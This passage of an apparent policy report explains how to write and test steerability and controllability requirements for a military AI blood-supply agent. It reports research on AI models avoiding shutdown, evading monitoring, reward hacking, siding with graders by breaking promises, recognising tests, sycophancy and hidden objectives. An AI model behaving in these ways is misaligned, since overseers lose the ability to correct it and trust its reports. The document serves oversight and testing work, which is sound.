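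Arbital's *The steering problem*, an older essay, is closer to what a military buyer wants. It is about how to use human-level abilities to build a program as useful as a well-motivated person, and it separates the difficulty of specifying goals from that of building agents that reliably pursue them. The essay treats the abilities as black boxes, so any steering must come from outside. The White House also wrote about pursuing objectives, but it added the word "internal", which neither the essay nor the tests of writing style require.

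### Instructions, training and changes to activations

Giving a model instructions is the easiest way to steer it. An operator adds "keep ten days of blood in reserve" to the text that the supply agent's model receives with each stock report. The agent's orders change because the model's input has changed, but the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. If a later software change drops the instruction from the input, the agent goes back to ordering as before.

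Even a short instruction can have a large effect. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* used 76 scenarios designed to elicit behavior such as avoiding shutdown or evading monitoring. When the prompt ended with a few words in favor of finishing the task without interruption, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters showed such behavior in 82 percent of its answers. When the prompt ended with a demand for openness and compliance with overrides, it did so in 3 percent. One instruction can therefore suppress a behavior that another brings back. A version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions changed much less, from 60 to 25 percent, so the effect of an instruction evidently depends heavily on earlier training. Another AI model judged the answers, and the experiment didn't test prompts without either ending, so it doesn't show what the model does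 by default.

Training changes the model's parameters. Trainers supply good examples or score the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the good ones more likely. If the supplier trained the supply agent on orders that maintain a ten-day reserve, the agent would tend to maintain one without being told. But the supplier could hardly retrain the agent within the hour the department allows for a change of priority, and each retrained version would need new reliability tests.

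Training can also appear to remove something from a model while leaving it in place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of them appear to hide it instead.

Narrow training can also change behavior far outside its subject, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training a model to cheat for a higher score also increased its misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in the training. Wording the training prompts so that they permit the cheating reduces this effect but does not reliably prevent it. If the supplier trains the supply agent to exaggerate one hospital's needs to get around a slow warehouse,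 the agent might start to misreport other things, and a test limited to that hospital's orders would miss it.

The third method changes the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. The parameters don't change, and the effect ends when the researchers stop intervening.

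Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 48 percent when researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user intended harm, and returned to 93 percent when they weakened a single internal feature associated with refusal. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would count this very precise intervention as an improvement, even though it led the model to give correct answers to users who had indicated a harmful purpose.

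Changing activations directly is not necessarily better than using simpler methods. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Chang and colleagues cite, compared ways of steering language models. Its title summarises the result as "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", which are tools for splitting activations into separate concepts. Shone and Dunlap had better results with individual neurons, which steered open-weight models about as well as methods that need training. The department would still need access to the model's internals to change activations directly, and a supplier that offers the model only as an online service may not provide it.

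The memorandum does not specify which methods count as steering. A supplier could argue that rewriting the agent's stored instructions is enough, since they are part of the system, although DARPA wants more than that. A contract can avoid this argument by specifying the result and how long it must last. For example, the agent might have to follow a new priority, without reminders, until an operator changes it. A tester could enter the priority in the morning, send the agent a normal day's stock reports, and check the last orders before midnight.

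### Measuring how far the agent moved

A pass-or-fail test of steering doesn't show whether an agent moved in the right direction but not far enough, or did as asked but also changed something else. Chang and colleagues measure both problems by treating a request as a movement between two points.

Suppose the department tracks two quantities on scales from 0 to 1. One is the blood reserve, where 1 means 20 days. The other is the share of orders that travel by air, where 1 means all of them. The operators ask for six more days of blood and no change in air transport, so the requested change is *r* = (0.3, 0). The agent adds 3.6 days of blood and moves another 12 percent of all orders onto aircraft, so the actual change is *m* = (0.18, 0.12). The error is the distance between the two:

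|*r* − *m*| = √(0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.17.

The shortfall is the missing part of the requested change, divided by the whole of it:

(0.3 − 0.18) / 0.3 = 40%.

The side effect is the sideways movement, divided by the length of the actual movement:

0.12 / √(0.18² + 0.12²) ≈ 55%.

In the main test, Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 requests to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing the levels at random. Its median side effect was 72 percent. It did worse when a request went against the usual pattern, such as asking for a text that was harder to read but less formal. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current one may well do better, but unusual combinations are still worth testing. If large reserves and frequent flights usually went together in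 the supply agent's training data, a request for larger reserves and fewer flights would be a good test.

More detailed prompts reduced the shortfall, but the side effects remained severe. The researchers then trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to change either reading difficulty or formality without changing the other. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests. The middle column includes both overshooting and falling short.

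| Version | Error | Shortfall or overshoot | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to move the right distance | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to avoid side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on one component made the other worse, so a contract that limits only the shortfall gives the supplier a reason to tolerate side effects. Low side effects can also mean that the model barely changed the text. Before training, the small model copied the original text in 13 percent of cases.

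A drafter who uses these measures has to specify the scales in the contract. If 1 on the reserve scale meant 10 days instead of 20, the same orders would give the same shortfall of 40 percent, but the side effect would fall from 55 to 32 percent and the error would rise from 0.17 to 0.27. The contract should also require overshooting to be reported separately, because too much blood and too little cause different problems. It also has to list everything that should stay the same, because the formula leaves out changes in anything that isn't measured.

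### Different objectives behind the same behavior

An agent that does well on all these measures may still have learned the wrong objective. Training rewards behavior, so two objectives that would lead to the same orders in every training case earn the same score, even if the trainers intended only one of them.

DARPA distinguishes two ways this goes wrong. In *goal misspecification*, the training objective or reward does not accurately capture what people want. Suppose the supplier scores the supply agent by the number of days on which no hospital reports a shortage. The agent learns to send each hospital 30 units of blood a day when it uses 10. It gets a perfect score because no hospital runs short, but two-thirds of the blood expires. The Arbital essay describes the same problem with an AI that organizes a conference. If people evaluate the result superficially, the AI designs the conference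 to do well on superficial measures.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the score may be right, but the agent learns something that only coincided with it during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the well-known example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

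The supply agent could make a similar mistake. The department wants scarce blood to go to the hospital with the greatest need, and the supplier scores the agent on exactly that. But in every training case, the neediest hospital was also the largest, so an agent that always chose the largest hospital would also get a perfect score. Then a small hospital near a new front receives heavy casualties and needs the blood most. The agent delivers the right quantity on time, but to the largest hospital.

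That competence distinguishes misgeneralization from an ordinary robustness failure. DARPA describes misgeneralization as a learned capability that fails in a new situation. That description would also cover an agent that is only confused by an unfamiliar form. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may show no sign of confusion, so the handover rule in the robustness requirement would not catch it.

The two problems also need different checks. The department can find a misspecified goal by reading the scoring rule and asking how an agent could earn a high score without helping the hospitals. Reading the rule won't expose a misgeneralized goal, because the rule is correct. The tester has to use cases that separate need from what coincided with it in training, such as 50 cases in which the neediest hospital is not the largest. If the agent gets them all right, it is probably not following size,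 but it could still be following something else that coincides with need in those cases, such as the length of the hospital's report.

### A model that follows its grader

Adding test cases may not help against an agent that has learned to seek a high score for its own sake. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*, and call the process that scores the outputs the *grader*. A reward-seeking supply agent would send blood to the neediest hospital whenever it expected the grader to check for that, so it would pass the 50 cases too.

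In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI published a way to detect this. Højmark and colleagues take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way around. If *f* is one of the styles, the measure is

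gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers it) − (rate of *f* when the users prefer it).

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers put the information into training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may recognize that it is being tested and choose whatever it expects the evaluator to approve.

They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

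The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish the task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leaders wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and leaders wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

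These versions had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method looks fairly sound. When the researchers trained three versions of another model to please a known party, the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. On three other tests, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The method also found an average gap of 86 points for a model that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model that cheated less, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

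An acceptance test is also a grader, which is awkward for a buyer. The department could ask the supplier to run a version of the experiment on the supply agent. The supplier would teach one copy that the acceptance testers reward low cost while the medical command wants large reserves, and teach the other copy the reverse. If 70 percent of the first copy's orders favored low cost and 20 percent of the second's did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the testers' favor. An agent that followed the medical command would have a negative gap. The experiment requires the ability to retrain the model, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

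### Whether anyone can check the objectives directly

Researchers can now learn useful things by looking inside a model, but not enough to certify its objectives. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully, which had proved difficult, to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were more promising. Anthropic already bases monitors on them, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

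Such tools are increasingly needed because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a supplier offered the supply agent's written explanations as proof of the agent's objectives, the evidence would be weak.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's activations into words. It uses two copies of a model. One describes a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool uncovered cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. This is useful because Anthropic warns that a model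 may behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a faithful description, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

Other tools detect narrower signs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward, and detectors that can pick it up in real time. Such a detector could warn the department that the supply agent is gaming its score on a particular order, but it would not list the agent's objectives.

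Auditors practice on models whose hidden flaws are known to the people who trained them. In 2025, four human teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score AI outputs, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public replica of the model for testing other auditing methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that automated auditors were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model when they had the team's translation tool.

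Unlike these exercises, an audit of the department's supply agent has no known answer to check against. If the audit finds nothing, the agent may have no hidden objective, or the auditors may have missed one. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* is more skeptical and declines to infer "intent" or other mental properties from a model's outputs, because incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model can fit the same observations.

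A contract can require the supplier to report any evidence of a competing objective, whether from internal monitors or the agent's written reasoning, without treating a lack of such evidence as a pass.

### A requirement that tests behavior

A steerability requirement for the supply agent might read: "When an authorized operator changes the target for blood reserves, orders sent more than one hour later shall produce between 80 and 120 percent of the requested change. The share of orders sent by air and the stock of every other critical item shall stay within 5 percent of their previous values, unless the operator asks for them to change. The agent shall keep to the new target without reminders until an authorized operator changes it. The supplier shall demonstrate this without a failure in 59 target changes chosen by the department." A pass shows how the agent behaved in these tests, but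 not which objectives it has learned or how it will behave in situations that the tests did not cover.

Fifty-nine successful changes of target in a row support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one change in 20 would fail. Each change counts as one trial, however many orders follow it. Total cost is not on the list of things that must stay the same, because larger reserves cost more.

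The department should choose some changes that go against the usual pattern, such as larger reserves with fewer flights. It should also mix the trials with ordinary work on simulated hospitals, so that the agent has as few clues as possible that it is being tested. The supplier should have to tell the department if it finds the agent reasoning about its test score during any of the 59 trials, even if every order was correct.

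## Writing and testing a controllability requirement

Steerability tests can't rule out that the supply agent has learned a wrong objective, so its operators also need to be able to catch its mistakes while it is in use. To test this, the department causes a fault and measures how long the operators take to deal with it. The White House defined controllability as monitoring plus corrective action but set no time limit, so the drafter has to work out how quickly the operators need to respond.

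### Why the definition joins monitoring to corrective action

The memorandum does not explain its wording, but there are good reasons to require both monitoring and correction. Operators who can correct a system but not monitor it will act too late or correct the wrong thing. Suppose the supply agent's operators can cancel orders but cannot see them. They learn of a mistake when a hospital telephones about the wrong boxes, and then have to guess which other orders to cancel. If they could see the orders but not cancel them, they could only watch as 400 units of blood left for a hospital that needs 40.

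The definition also covers "operation and outcomes". In the earlier example of the hospital near the fighting, each order looks normal on the screen, and the problem appears only when the surgeons run out of anaesthetic. But checking outcomes alone finds problems late. If a misrouted order takes a day to arrive, the agent will have issued another 1,000 orders before anyone complains.

Another advantage of the definition is that it works for a system whose internal workings nobody understands. A clerk can compare an order with the hospital's usual consumption and pause the agent without knowing why the model proposed the order. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability, likewise notes that controllability can be important for AI systems that are not fully explainable or verifiable.

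The clerk still has to recognize a bad order. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, consider real-time supervision meaningless when, for example, AI models change the code of complex software, because even the software's developers often don't understand the effects. A clerk without medical training may likewise be unable to judge an order for an unfamiliar drug.

Being able to stop the agent does not guarantee that the hospitals get their supplies. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish control of an AI system from control of the things people care about. If a clerk needs five minutes to write an order by hand, the 1,000 orders placed each day would take about 83 hours. A department with no other way to place those orders can control the agent without controlling the supply of blood.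 NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook that accompanies the agency's AI risk framework, therefore recommends planning for backup systems before anyone has to switch an AI system off.

### Two ideas from control theory

"Controllability" also has a precise mathematical meaning, which a supplier's engineers may have in mind. In this sense, which goes back to work Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, a system is *controllable* if someone can use its inputs to drive it from any state to any other. It is *observable* if someone can infer its internal state from its outputs over time.

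A small example shows the difference. Suppose the supply agent bases its orders partly on its own earlier orders, so that any excess stock snowballs. Let *x*₁ be the excess of saline, *x*₂ the excess of blood and *u* the operators' adjustment, with time in weeks:

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *A* = diag(1, 2) and *B* = (1, 0).

The saline excess changes at the rate *x*₁ + *u* and the blood excess at the rate 2*x*₂. Kalman's test finds the rank of the matrix whose columns are *B* and *AB*, which is the number of linearly independent columns. Both columns are (1, 0), so the rank is 1. A system with two quantities to control needs a rank of 2, so this one fails. The operators can adjust the saline as they like, but an excess of 10 units of blood will grow to 74 in a week whatever they do.

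If the same adjustment affected both products, *B* would be (1, 1) and *AB* would be (1, 2), so the rank would be 2 and the system would pass. A single adjustment would be enough because the two excesses grow at different speeds, and the operators could vary the adjustment over time to correct both.

The test for observability is similar. If the operators' screen shows only saline, they can never infer the excess of blood, but if it shows only the total of the two, they can work out both from how the total changes.

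Observability resembles the monitoring half of the memorandum's definition but is stricter, because the operators would have to be able to infer the whole internal state. Kalman's controllability is closer to the memorandum's *steerability*, because it means being able to reach any chosen target. Corrective action can be much cruder than that. The operators in the example could stop the blood excess from growing by disconnecting the agent. The rank test does not cover this option, because disconnecting the agent changes the equations themselves.

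Passing the test would not prove that the agent is controllable in the memorandum's sense either, because the test sets no limit on the size of the adjustment and does not require anyone to be watching. It also assumes that engineers know *A* and *B*. Manheim and Homewood likewise say that early control theory requires a known system and sufficient feedback. No one can write down such equations for a large AI model, so a supplier that calls its agent "controllable" in Kalman's sense should have to explain where it got them.

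### States and handovers in ISO/IEC TS 8200

TS 8200 is more useful to a drafter. It uses the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, which leaves out monitoring, but it also sets two conditions for achieving controllability. The system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A contract that includes both conditions covers monitoring as well as intervention.

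A *state* is a phase of operation. The supply agent might have three: ordering, holding (when it drafts orders but doesn't send them) and stopped. ISO/IEC recommends choosing states that are meaningful for the system's work, last long enough to test, and are visible to qualified people, for example in a log. A tester can then put the agent into the holding state and check that it sends no orders.

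The specification classifies uncertain states as unsafe. If the clerk's screen freezes and nobody can tell whether the agent is holding, the operators should assume it is not. The specification also defines an *out of control state*, in which the system cannot receive or execute instructions, for instance because communications have failed. Field networks fail often, so the contract should state what happens when they do. For example, the software that sends the orders could hold them automatically after five minutes without contact with the control desk.

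Handing control from one person to another creates risks. In TS 8200, a *transfer of control* changes who can intervene but is not an intervention. If the night clerk logs off at seven and the day clerk logs on at ten past, then for ten minutes nobody can pause the agent. If both are logged on, one may release an order that the other has deliberately held. A contract can prevent the gap by requiring the day clerk to confirm the takeover before the night clerk's access ends.

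ISO/IEC notes that uncertainty during a transfer of control can affect both the system and the controller. Suppose a clerk takes over while the agent is halfway through a hospital's 25 daily orders. The clerk may not know which orders the agent has sent and may send some twice, while the agent may carry on with the rest. The contract could require every takeover to happen between orders and the screen to list sent and unsent orders separately.

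TS 8200 defines the cost of control to include time, materials and side effects outside the system. A two-hour hold on all orders delays about 83 of them, even if the alarm was false, and a clerk who worries about that may hesitate to impose one. Holding one average hospital's orders for two hours delays only about two, so the clerk should have that option as well.

### How fast the operators have to be

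Operators have to detect a fault, decide what to do and act before the harm exceeds what the department can accept. If the fault produces bad orders at a steady rate, the number that get through is

bad orders = bad orders per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to act).

Suppose a fault sends 20 percent of the supply agent's orders to the wrong hospital. At 1,000 orders a day, that is 200 bad orders a day, or about 8.3 an hour. The operators' screen updates every six hours, the clerk needs an hour to get a superior's approval, and the stop command takes ten minutes to work. In the worst case, the loop takes 7 hours 10 minutes, and about 60 bad orders go out in that time. If the department accepts at most ten, the loop can take no longer than 72 minutes (10/8.3 = 1.2 hours).

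| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Act | Whole loop | Bad orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hourly screen, superior approves the stop | 6 h | 1 h | 10 min | 7 h 10 min | 60 |
| Six-hourly screen, clerk may stop the agent alone | 6 h | 5 min | 10 min | 6 h 15 min | 52 |
| Clerk checks one order in ten as it goes out | 3 h 22 min | 5 min | 10 min | 3 h 37 min | 30 |
| Program checks every order as it goes out | 20 min | 5 min | 10 min | 35 min | 5 |

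Only the last arrangement meets the limit. Giving the clerk more authority prevents only eight bad orders, because detection takes up most of the time.

The detection times in the last two rows are based on the chance that *n* checked orders include no misrouted one. This chance is 0.8^*n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 14. The agent issues 14 orders in about 20 minutes, but a clerk who checks one in ten must wait for 140 orders, which takes 3 hours 22 minutes. A simple program could check every order by comparing its destination with the hospital that sent the stock report.

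The limit of 72 minutes applies only to this fault. If every order went to the wrong hospital, the tenth would leave after about 14 minutes. If the fault also made the agent work ten times as fast, the tenth would leave in under a minute and a half, before a clerk could reasonably respond. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car, which is too fast for humans to supervise, so engineers control it by setting strict limits in advance. For the supply agent, a separate program could refuse to send more than 60 orders an hour. Even if every order were wrong, the operators would have ten minutes before the tenth left.

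Delaying shipments also leaves more time to cancel bad orders. If every order waits an hour at the warehouse, where a clerk can still cancel it, the loop can take 2.2 hours without letting more than ten bad orders through. Urgent orders for blood couldn't wait that long, so they would need a faster check.

### Knight Capital and the GPT-4o update

The losses of Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, show how much damage a fast system can do while people look for the cause of a fault. The system was conventional software, not AI. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

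In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. On 1 August, customers' orders activated old code on that server. This code was originally designed to stop once a customer's order was filled, but years earlier Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares and never retested the rest of the code. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

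From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up. Their monitoring tool didn't display the firm's limits, so they had to memorize them, and its reports became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

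Knight's staff then tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the router would not have required a diagnosis. The supply agent's operators should therefore have both the means and written permission to stop it before they know what is wrong.

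The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. A similar check on the supply agent would count the orders sent for each hospital and hold them if they far exceeded what the hospital requested.

OpenAI took days, not minutes, to correct a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The timeline was as follows:

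- Thursday, 24 April 2025: OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Saturday and Sunday: staff monitored early use and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended.
- Late Sunday night: they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm.
- Monday, 28 April: they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

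The whole process took about five days, and more than half of that was spent on detection. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it overrode expert testers who felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. User approval was a particularly poor way to detect the problem, since people often like agreeable answers. The supply agent's operators would have a similar problem if they relied on complaints from hospitals, because a hospital that receives too much blood has little reason to complain.

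The department should copy OpenAI's two-step correction by pausing the supply agent first and then restoring an earlier version. If the agent kept running during the 24-hour restoration, it could send another 200 orders to the wrong hospitals. Both failures followed a software update, so the operators should watch the agent most closely after each update.

### What car safety adds

Car engineers already rate whether people can recover from a machine's faults. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, classifies a dangerous event by its severity, the driver's exposure to situations where it could happen, and its controllability. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), controllability means the ability of an average driver, with standard training and in a suitable condition, to avoid harm. The classes run from C0, "controllable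 in general", through C1 and C2 to C3, "difficult or impossible to control".

The standard thus judges controllability by what an average driver can do, not an expert. A test of the supply agent should likewise use ordinary duty clerks, not the supplier's engineers. The rating also depends on whether anyone can respond. It generally rises to C3, the worst class, for vehicles that can drive themselves without constant supervision, because the person inside may be unable to take over. By the same logic, the supply agent would be rated C3 on any night when nobody was at the desk, however well the cancel button worked.

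Engineers can check controllability by causing a fault and counting how many drivers cope with it. If 20 out of 20 succeed, the test supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 85 percent of such drivers would. The reasoning is the same as for runs of correct orders. If only 85 percent of drivers could cope, the chance that 20 drivers chosen at random would all succeed is

0.85^20 ≈ 0.039,

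or 3.9 percent, which is below the 5 percent that the confidence level allows. A single failure among the 20 would lower the supported figure from about 86 to 78 percent. To support a claim of 99 percent, 299 drivers in a row would have to succeed.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, a BMW study by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, is an example of such a test. In it, 20 drivers supervised a car that steered itself on a highway in Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift out of its lane twice, once with a warning and once without. The researchers judged both drifts controllable by all 20 drivers. In the 18 cases with usable video, reaction times ranged from about 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and were shorter with a warning.

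The researchers triggered the drifts only when the driver was attentive and there was little traffic nearby. The result therefore supports the 85 percent claim under those conditions, but not for tired or distracted drivers. Each driver experienced two drifts, so the 40 drifts shouldn't be counted as tests of 40 people. In interviews afterward, some participants expressed the mistaken belief that the system was responsible for the driving. A clerk who thinks the supply agent checks its own work might likewise pay less attention at three in the morning than during an announced test.

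The car also had a fallback for drivers who looked away. It prompted the driver to pay attention, then urgently prompted them to take over, and stopped if they still did nothing. The supply agent could hold its orders if nobody acknowledged an alert. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, adds in its analysis of automated lane centering that a request to take over should leave the driver enough time to resume driving.

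*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding measures of transferability and predictability to the standard's controllability rating. Engineers would also have to look for single faults that make the fallback less reliable and the vehicle's behavior harder to anticipate. A network failure could be such a fault for the supply agent, because it could block the handover to a clerk and freeze the clerk's screen, so the department should test for both effects together.

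### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that people often use interchangeably. In their account, control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and management, and often aims to detect failures, repair the damage or discourage repetition. They emphasize that oversight can prevent harm only if someone also has control. For example, an alarm about misrouted orders can't prevent harm if the clerk who hears it can't stop the orders.

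The memorandum's definition of controllability does not make this distinction. A unit that audited the supply agent's orders once a month and then corrected its settings could argue that it monitored outcomes and took corrective action "as needed". In that month, the fault in the earlier example would have misrouted about 6,000 orders. Audits are still worthwhile because they can find problems that develop too slowly for a clerk to notice in a single shift. But the contract should list audits separately, and they should not count as evidence that operators can stop a fault in time.

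Requiring a person to approve every order doesn't necessarily provide control either. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include people only to meet a formal requirement, without giving them a real chance to use their judgment. The department can test for this by adding a few obviously wrong orders to the clerk's queue each week and blocking them at the warehouse. If the clerk approves most of them, the review is not working.

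Whether supervision counts as control or oversight also depends on where the department draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human quality inspector, who could be considered part of the system or an outside check on it. They accept either description as long as the organization states what the supervision is for and how it works. They are more doubtful about controlling systems with unlimited scope, because no one can set limits in advance for situations no one has described. This is a good reason to let the supply agent order only from approved lists and give it no other powers.

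### A requirement that sets a time limit

A controllability requirement for the supply agent might read: "The control desk shall show each order within one minute of issue, beside the hospital's request and usual consumption. If a fault sends one order in five to the wrong hospital, the duty clerk shall be able to stop all new orders before more than ten misrouted orders have gone out. The clerk shall not need to diagnose the fault or get a superior's approval first. If nobody acknowledges an alert within 15 minutes, the system shall automatically hold all new orders."

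The automatic hold is there in case the clerk has fallen asleep. Detecting the fault takes 20 minutes, the wait takes 15 and the hold needs ten to take effect, so the whole loop takes 45 minutes and about six bad orders get through. Chin and colleagues note that some companies' safety policies address the risk that models will undermine human control, so the hold should work without the agent's cooperation.

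To test the requirement, the department can connect the agent to a simulated warehouse and cause faults without telling the clerks when to expect them. The testers should record when the fault began, when the alert appeared, when the clerk pressed stop and when the last order left. The time of the last order matters more than the time the clerk pressed stop, because queued orders may still go out. Comparing the times also shows whether to improve the alert, the clerk's instructions or the stop function.

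Twenty-nine successes in a row would support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the clerks stop such a fault in time in at least 90 percent of cases. The night shift needs its own 29 trials, since daytime results don't show how clerks perform at night. If only a few clerks take part, the result applies only to them, not to their replacements. The testers should include some shifts without a fault, to count false alarms, and repeat some trials with the supplier's online service cut off, to check that the stop works without the supplier.

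Stopping new orders doesn't recall those already on their way. In 72 minutes the agent sends 50 orders at its normal rate, or up to 72 at the maximum rate of 60 an hour. At a minute each, a clerk could check them all in 50 to 72 minutes. The contract should require a list of these orders and a way to recall the trucks.

The requirement also needs a rule for restarting the agent. NIST recommends setting shutdown thresholds in advance, preserving the evidence, finding the root cause and establishing criteria for returning the system to use. Without such criteria, a clerk under pressure from 40 hospitals might restart the agent before the fault is fixed.

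## Resolving conflicts between the four properties

The supply agent's contract now has a requirement for each property, and those requirements can conflict. For example, holding every order for an hour makes mistakes easier to cancel but delays every delivery by an hour. In practice, the conflict over who may act on a system has caused the most trouble.

### Who may act

The memorandum requires that people be able to correct AI systems, but it limits who may have that ability. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of a system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Because the ban covers the capability, a supplier's promise never to use a remote switch is not enough.

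The sentence is ambiguous about whether the government can approve all of these powers or only modification. Nguyen, in his half of the piece with Horowitz, takes it to mean all of them. On that reading, a supplier could keep an off switch that only an official can unlock. On the narrower reading, even a locked switch would be forbidden, so a buyer who plans to rely on a lock should first get the agency's lawyers to confirm the broader reading.

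The definitions don't help because they don't specify who does the steering or correcting, which is what the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let military users apply Claude to foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but kept the two limits that started the dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses" and objected to a private company having a veto.

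Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during an operation. He also accused the company of wanting an "approval role". He later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of interfering. Once the department or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The limits on use were only contract terms. The government version included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. In the California case, the government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

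Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she interpreted it as targeting covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

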